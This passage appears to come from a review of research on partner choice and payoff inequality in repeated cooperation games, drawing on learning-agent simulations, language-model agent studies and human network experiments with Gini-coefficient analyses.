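Under out-for-tat, an agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated as well. Partners who have just cooperated tend to be frequent cooperators, so the agent's second partner cooperates with probability μ + V on average. An agent who always cooperates therefore earns

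bV − 2c

more than one who always defects.

Reverse out-for-tat, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, gives the same result as keeping cooperative pairs together. A cooperator always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ, while a defector keeps any partner who defected. The defector's second partner cooperates with probability μ − V, so the difference is again V.

If pairs always stay together or always switch, an agent's actions don't affect who its second partner is, so it only loses c per round by cooperating. Russell and colleagues prove that under both rules the population ends up defecting, whatever its starting point. Always staying might sustain cooperation if agents could retaliate, but these agents can't, because each has only one probability of cooperating.

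Cooperation therefore needs agents who differ in how often they cooperate. If they all cooperate with the same probability, V is 0 and a partner who has just cooperated is no better than a stranger. V is at most 1/4, when half of the agents always cooperate and half always defect, so with two rounds b must be more than 8c. Russell and colleagues give the requirement as b > 4c, but that would only make up for the loss in the first round. Longer episodes relax the requirement, because a good partnership then lasts longer.

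In the simulations of 1,000 agents, b was 3 and c was 0.1, so V had to exceed 0.067. V started at 0.05 in the main comparison, yet a group of cooperators still formed under both rules. Chance probably increased V, because each agent learns from its own few games and agents who start out similar become different. A higher learning rate strengthens this effect. Even when all agents started with a probability of exactly 0.5, fast learning produced a group of cooperators under out-for-tat, but slow learning did not.

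The populations split into agents who nearly always cooperate and agents who nearly always defect. If a share p always cooperate, the payoff gap under out-for-tat, from the formula above, is bp(1 − p) − 2c per two-round episode. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, cooperators earn 3.75 and defectors 3.2 when p is one half. Cooperators earn more whenever p is between about 7% and 93%. Above 93%, a defector whose partner leaves almost always finds another cooperator, so defectors earn more again. This helps explain why defectors survive in these populations.

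### Learners with other goals

All of these agents try to maximise their own payoff. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, gave some of their agents other goals. Their 16 agents choose partners and play much as those of Anastassacos and colleagues do. One of the nine types is selfish, four are prosocial, and four are antisocial opposites of the prosocial types. One prosocial type, for example, is rewarded for the pair's joint payoff, and another for every act of cooperation. Each population has eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

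Some of the moral types led selfish agents to cooperate more. Payoff does not measure success for the moral types. An agent rewarded for cooperating with everyone has no reason to leave a partner who exploits it, however large the payoff gap becomes. One antisocial type is rewarded for defecting on agents who have just cooperated, so it should seek out the same partners a cooperator would choose.

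### Language models as players

Researchers have also put language models into these games. The models read a description of the game and its history and answer with a move, rather than learning from payoffs during play as the agents above do. For experiments that let the models choose partners, the published results cover cooperation but not what cooperators and defectors earned. Those payoffs are available only for games in which the models couldn't choose.

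Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, placed eight agents in a network for 16 rounds. A cooperator paid $0.05 per partner, and each partner received $0.10. After each round, agents might get the chance to drop a partner or add one. Mixed groups had two agents running on each of four small models. On networks that started random, Mistral agents cooperated in every round and Phi3 agents in 37% of rounds. The overall average was 76%.

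By a rough estimate from these figures, the Phi3 agents probably earned more than the Mistral agents, unless others often defected on them. If partners treated everyone alike, a tie would bring in about $0.076 per round. A Mistral agent would pay $0.05 of that and keep $0.026, while a Phi3 agent would pay less than $0.02 on average and keep about $0.058. Mistral agents would then need more than twice as many partners to earn the same. Each agent had only seven possible partners and, on average, about five by the end, so the Phi3 agents are unlikely to have lost enough partners to close the gap.

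The instructions also affected cooperation and scores. Averaged over these experiments, agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise the group's. Average final scores rose in the same order, from 2.86 to 3.40 and 3.59.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* that adding reputations had a large effect. They used 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some told to care about the group and others about themselves. After each game, an agent wrote down an opinion of its partner, gave it a score between −1 and 1, decided whether to keep the connection, and could gossip about the partner to others.

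In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation reached 93% with the whole system and 9% without it. Agents who could form opinions but not gossip still cooperated 90% of the time, so their own experience seems to have mattered most. Cooperators formed dense clusters, and defectors ended up isolated. Agents who cooperated more had better reputations, but a better reputation doesn't necessarily mean a higher payoff. In a second game, about saving energy, roughly 90% of the gossip was positive, so these agents rarely warned each other about defectors.

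*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) reports payoffs by personality type. Each agent is a small Llama model told to act like one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types, and it plays 20 rounds with a partner it can't leave. "Thinking" types cooperated in 22% of rounds and earned 45.5 on average, while "Feeling" types cooperated in 76% and earned 41.2. If opponents had cooperated with both groups at the overall rate of 49%, the gap would have been much wider, with "Thinking" types earning about 53 and "Feeling" types about 36.

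Opponents must have cooperated more with the Feeling types, which removed about three quarters of the difference. Removing the history of play barely changed how much the opponents cooperated, so they were probably reacting to the personality label in their instructions. If that is right, a defector with a friendly label could exploit these agents for a long time.

Qiu also placed 50 such agents on fixed networks. Giving the best-connected 10% a cooperative personality raised cooperation from 44% to 68% and the average payoff from 9.5 to 10.6 per round. Giving them a competitive personality lowered cooperation to 28% and the average payoff to 8.4. The agents could not cut ties, so these results can't show whether others would have left the competitive hubs, as the visitors did in the hawk–dove game of Foley and colleagues.

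LLM agents may behave too much alike to be useful for studying inequality. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine language models with people who had played the same game on the same networks, which the players couldn't change. The closest model matched the general course of cooperation over time. On a regular grid, however, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.069 among its agents and 0.170 among people. On a network where players had different numbers of neighbours, the two figures were close, at 0.148 and 0.158, but when partners changed at random every round, the agents again varied much less than people. A simulation whose agents behave almost alike will tend to understate the payoff inequality that comes from differences in behaviour.

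## Do experiments with people show the same inequality?

Researchers have run many experiments in which people play these games and can change partners, but mostly to find out when people cooperate. Most of the evidence on inequality comes from later analyses of the same data. Payoffs are usually less spread out when people can change partners. There is much less evidence on whether cooperators earn more than defectors, and in some of the best-known experiments people who kept defecting may well have earned more than cooperators.

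### The standard experiment

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested whether people cooperate more when they can change their ties. They recruited nearly 800 people online, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011). *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. Groups averaged 20 people, and a random fifth of all pairs had a tie at the start. In each round, participants made one choice that applied to all their partners: they either paid 50 points per partner so that each partner received 100, or paid nothing. Another round followed with probability 0.8, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

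After each round, the experimenters drew random pairs, told one member of each pair how the other had just behaved, and let that person make or cut the tie without the other's consent. When they drew 10% of pairs per round, cooperation fell over time, as it did on fixed networks and networks that changed at random. When they drew 30%, cooperation stayed high. Participants mostly cut ties to defectors and made ties to cooperators.

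Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave people more control over their ties. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds with T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = −1, and everyone started with five partners. Participants could see everyone's recent moves and propose a tie to anyone. A new tie needed the other person's consent, but either person could cut an existing tie.

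On fixed networks, cooperation declined. When people could change ties at least every three rounds, cooperation mostly stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end, and average payoffs were several times higher than on fixed networks. For most of the game, cooperators had more ties to each other, and fewer to defectors, than expected by chance.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, even one change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly. Rand and colleagues drew 10% of pairs per round, which gives each person in a group of 20 about one decision per round, yet this did not sustain cooperation. This is probably because Wang and colleagues' participants could choose whom to approach or drop, while Rand and colleagues' participants had to decide about whomever the draw gave them. Letting people move on a grid also had no noticeable effect on cooperation in Antonioni,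 Tomassini and Sánchez's *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2015). Clusters of cooperators formed but soon dissolved, because those at the edge stopped tolerating defectors.

### Fixed networks are usually more unequal

Nishi, Shirado and Christakis (2015), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality*, analysed 90 groups with 1,529 participants. They used the same game as Rand and colleagues, but it lasted 15 rounds and everyone began with 500 units. The experimenters selected between 0% and 100% of pairs after each round. Average wealth was highest, at 4,712 units, when they selected 70%.

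Nishi and colleagues show three groups as typical examples. The last row of the table leaves out the 500 units that everyone started with. Including them makes payoffs look more equal, especially in poor groups.

| | Fixed network | 70% of pairs per round | All pairs every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final wealth | 1,623 | 4,583 | 3,863 |
| Gini coefficient of final wealth | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
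| Gini coefficient of earnings only | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Across all 90 groups, the differences were smaller. The fitted curve gives a Gini coefficient of 0.37 for fixed networks, 0.27 at a 70% rate of change and 0.29 at 100%. The evidence that inequality rises again at the highest rates is weak, because the curved part of the fit isn't statistically significant. The rate of change explained only about 13% of the variation between groups. Adding the share of cooperators and the number of ties raised this to 51%. At a given number of ties and rate of change, a group that cooperated 30 percentage points more had a Gini coefficient about 0.10 lower.

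In fixed networks, rich people also tended to have poor partners, as one would expect if defectors got rich at their partners' expense. When ties could change, this pattern disappeared, and at intermediate rates of change rich people had ties to each other slightly more often than expected by chance.

In *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao (2018) analyzed 33 experiments with 96 conditions, taken from 18 published studies. The groups had between 8 and 625 members and played different games for different stakes, so an average effect would mean little. They instead used a sign test, which compares the Gini coefficient in two conditions of the same experiment and counts only which is higher. If the conditions made no difference, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of seven out of seven going the expected way would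 be 1/128, or 0.008.

| Expected to be more unequal | Compared with | Comparisons that agree | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | Partners reshuffled at random | 7 of 7 | 0.008 |
| Fixed network | Partners chosen by participants | 14 of 20 | 0.058 |
| The same, with Nishi and colleagues' results added | | 22 of 28 | 0.002 |
| Clustered network | Random network | 8 of 9 | 0.020 |
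| Public record of behaviour | No record | 9 of 15 | 0.304 |
| Participants can pay to punish | No punishment | 10 of 11 | 0.006 |

In a clustered network, a person's partners tend to be partners of each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that this lets cooperators form groups that do well while defectors are left with each other. In some of the experiments, cooperators in clustered networks had ties to each other more often than expected by chance. Punishment probably increases inequality because, unlike cutting a tie, it lowers the punisher's own payoff, and the people who punish are mostly poor. In all 11 conditions with punishment, poorer participants punished more, though punishing may also have made them poor.

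The result for chosen partners, 22 out of 28, is less certain than it looks, because the sign test treats comparisons as independent and many of these share the same fixed-network groups. Of the original 20 comparisons, 18 come from the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which compared nine schedules for changing ties with a single fixed-network condition for each of two starting networks. If those few fixed groups happened to be unusually unequal, most of the 18 comparisons would point the same way. The eight comparisons added from Nishi and colleagues also share a single fixed-network condition. The finding that fixed networks are more unequal than reshuffled ones is more certain, since its seven comparisons come from seven experiments.

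A group can also be equal because everyone in it is poor. People who get new random partners every round can't exploit the same cooperator repeatedly, but Rand and colleagues found that cooperation declines under this rule too. Tsvetkova and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a group's inequality and its average wealth across their experiments, but in the 90 groups that Nishi and colleagues studied, richer groups were less unequal.

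### What a public record changes

A public record had no consistent effect on dispersion in that analysis. In the later paper with the simulation of altruists, defectors and conditional cooperators, Tsvetkova used data from nine experiments with groups of at least ten people, separated those with random partners from those with chosen partners, and measured both dispersion and correspondence.

When partners were random, the Gini coefficient was lower with a record in seven of eight comparisons (p = 0.035), as the simulation had predicted. When partners were chosen, the simulation had shown that a record could increase dispersion if there were many persistent defectors. In the experiments, the coefficient was higher with a record in only 10 of 23 comparisons, and significantly so in only one experiment, by Cuesta and colleagues.

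That experiment was unusual in two ways. Without a record, participants didn't know what their own partners had done, so they couldn't tell whom to drop. They also had little reason to drop anyone, because a cooperator neither gained nor lost anything from a defector. As a result, networks without a record were much denser. In most other experiments, participants knew how their partners had behaved even without a record, so they could exclude defectors.

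The prediction that a record improves correspondence received partial support. With random partners, payoffs followed cooperation more closely in six of eight comparisons, which could easily be chance (p = 0.145). With chosen partners, they did so in 12 of 15 (p = 0.018), but only after Tsvetkova set aside eight comparisons from groups in which over 95% of moves were cooperative. Excluding them is reasonable because a correlation between cooperation and payoff means little when nearly everyone cooperates, but the result still depends on a choice made after the data were collected. The test also doesn't establish whether cooperators earn more than defectors, since payoffs can follow cooperation more closely and still favour defectors.

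### Why people don't settle into leaders and exploiters

In the model by Eguíluz and colleagues, defectors kept the cooperators they exploited because those cooperators couldn't leave and they copied richer cooperators. People in these experiments can leave, and they don't copy richer cooperators.

Cooperators can leave defecting partners, but they don't always do so. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, only 10% of changes to ties were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals. A cooperator lost 1 point per round to a defecting partner but gained 4 from a new cooperating one, so adding partners was the better use of a limited number of changes. In some conditions, nearly everyone had ties to everyone else by round 4. When a few people then defected, cooperators defected too instead of cutting them off, and cooperation collapsed.

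A participant with 22 cooperating partners and one defecting partner earns 87 by cooperating with everyone, 88 by cutting the tie to the defector and cooperating with the rest, and 155 by defecting on everyone. Cutting the tie hardly helps the person who does it, and it hurts the defector only if many others do the same.

Wang and colleagues therefore changed the payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 to a defector and two defectors lost 1 each. The share of cuts rose to 22%. In seven of nine groups, cooperation was above 90% in at least nine of the 12 rounds. With these payoffs, a lone defector among 23 cooperating partners earns 161 in one round instead of 92. But if every partner then cuts the tie, the defector has no partners and misses out on 92 in every later round. Because each person needs only one cut, a group can isolate a defector at once even under a low limit on changes. Defecting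 then earns more overall only at the very end, roughly when cooperation broke down.

Many defectors also start to cooperate. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that participants who hadn't cooperated at first were twice as likely to become cooperative after others cut ties with them. Using the same data, Jordan and colleagues conclude that when ties changed often, defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, presumably to attract new partners. That can't be the full explanation, because over the whole game defectors in these networks still switched more often when more of their neighbours cooperated.

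Participants in this experiment didn't see what their neighbours earned. In some earlier experiments on fixed networks, participants could see this, and defectors tended to earn more than cooperators. Having many cooperating neighbours didn't make those defectors more likely to start cooperating, and Jordan and colleagues suspect that the payoff information discouraged them from cooperating. An experiment that hides payoffs therefore leaves out copying whoever earns more, the mechanism that drives most of the models, and people may cooperate more as a result.

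The change in behaviour could be strategic or reflect a real preference for cooperating. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, point out that earlier results fit both explanations. In Wang and colleagues' games, participants knew when the last round would be and cooperation collapsed near the end, which suggests that much of it was strategic.

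Outside the laboratory, people also adjust to those around them. Smith et al. (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, found that the best predictor of how much people cooperated was how much their current campmates did. They consider this inconsistent with models in which some people are always cooperative and others always selfish, including models of partner choice. If few people are permanent defectors, a payoff gap between cooperators and defectors matters less than in simulations with fixed types.

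### What do persistent defectors earn?

Some people do keep defecting. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, studied the same 90 groups as Nishi and colleagues and found "parasitic" defectors whose behaviour didn't seem to change when they lost ties. By the last round, cooperators had more ties than defectors at all rates of change, but having more ties isn't enough for cooperators to earn more. A cooperator earns at most 50 from each partner, while a defector earns 100 from each cooperating partner, so a cooperator needs at least twice as many ties to earn as much as a defector whose partners all cooperate.

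The rule for changing ties makes it hard for cooperators to avoid defectors. The experimenters drew a pair and let one of the two decide whether they would be tied. Bara and colleagues simulated the same rule with the same costs and benefits. If participants accepted only cooperators, as the agents in that model do, ties between cooperators and defectors would exist half the time, however often the experimenters drew pairs.

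Suppose a group has 17 people, the average size in these experiments, and cooperators all have ties to each other, while each defector has ties to half of the cooperators. With 11 cooperators and six defectors, a cooperator would earn 350 per round and a defector 550. With 15 cooperators and two defectors, they would earn 650 and 750. Cooperators would earn more than defectors only if each defector had ties to less than about 36% of the cooperators in the first case and 44% in the second.

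Participants departed from this calculation in ways that mostly helped defectors. In the early rounds, people wanted as many partners as possible and often made ties to defectors. Defectors took almost every chance to form ties with cooperators. Cooperators cut these ties faster than defectors remade them only when the experimenters drew 70% to 90% of pairs. At 100%, defectors caught up again, and cooperators who couldn't get rid of them began to defect.

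Persistent defectors probably earned more than cooperators in many of these groups, even where cooperation held up. This estimate is based on the rules and the reported behaviour, and it could be wrong if defectors were much more isolated than the calculation assumes. Measured payoffs offer similarly uncertain support. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that the richest participants on fixed networks could be either cooperators or defectors.

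Requiring consent should help cooperators, because defectors can't force ties on them. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, more opportunities to change ties never lowered cooperation, and defectors proposed ties to other defectors more than twice as often as to cooperators. But participants accepted so many partners that defectors could still do well. In a complete network with 20 cooperators and four defectors, a cooperator earns 72 per round and a defector earns 143.

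### Short games and limited numbers of partners

Isolation takes time to reduce a defector's lead, as in Tsvetkova's simulation, and most of these games were short. A defector that earns twice as much per round as a cooperator finishes ahead if it keeps its partners for three rounds out of five, or eight out of 15. When the experimenters drew 30% of pairs per round, a cooperator had only a 15% chance each round to decide whether to keep a given defecting partner. Even if the cooperator always cut the tie when given the chance, it would last nearly seven rounds on average, longer than the average game in that experiment.

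Longer games might therefore favour cooperators more than these experiments suggest. In the model by Abián and colleagues, willing agents needed 43 turns to pull ahead under some settings. But longer games also give defectors more time to find new partners, and small differences in wealth more time to grow. None of the experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues analysed let participants invest what they had earned. The highest Gini coefficient in their analysis was 0.34, well below the inequality of wealth in any country.

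The groups of people were also small compared with the simulated populations, which limits how many partners anyone can have. In a group of 17, the maximum is 16. Many of the experiments that Tsvetkova used to study public records paired each person with one partner at a time, and most of the others kept the number of partners similar. This rules out most of the inequality that arises when some cooperators have many more ties than others. Tsvetkova cites experimental markets by Frey and van de Rijt in which many buyers could choose the same seller. Sellers who happened to cooperate early attracted a disproportionate share of buyers, so a public record increased inequality in those markets.

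In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 108 people filled 2,256 places in 94 sessions, so each played about 21 games on average. Wang and colleagues adjusted for experience in their statistics, but experienced players may be quicker to cooperate early and to defect near the end than people who play only once. Nishi and colleagues' participants each played one game.
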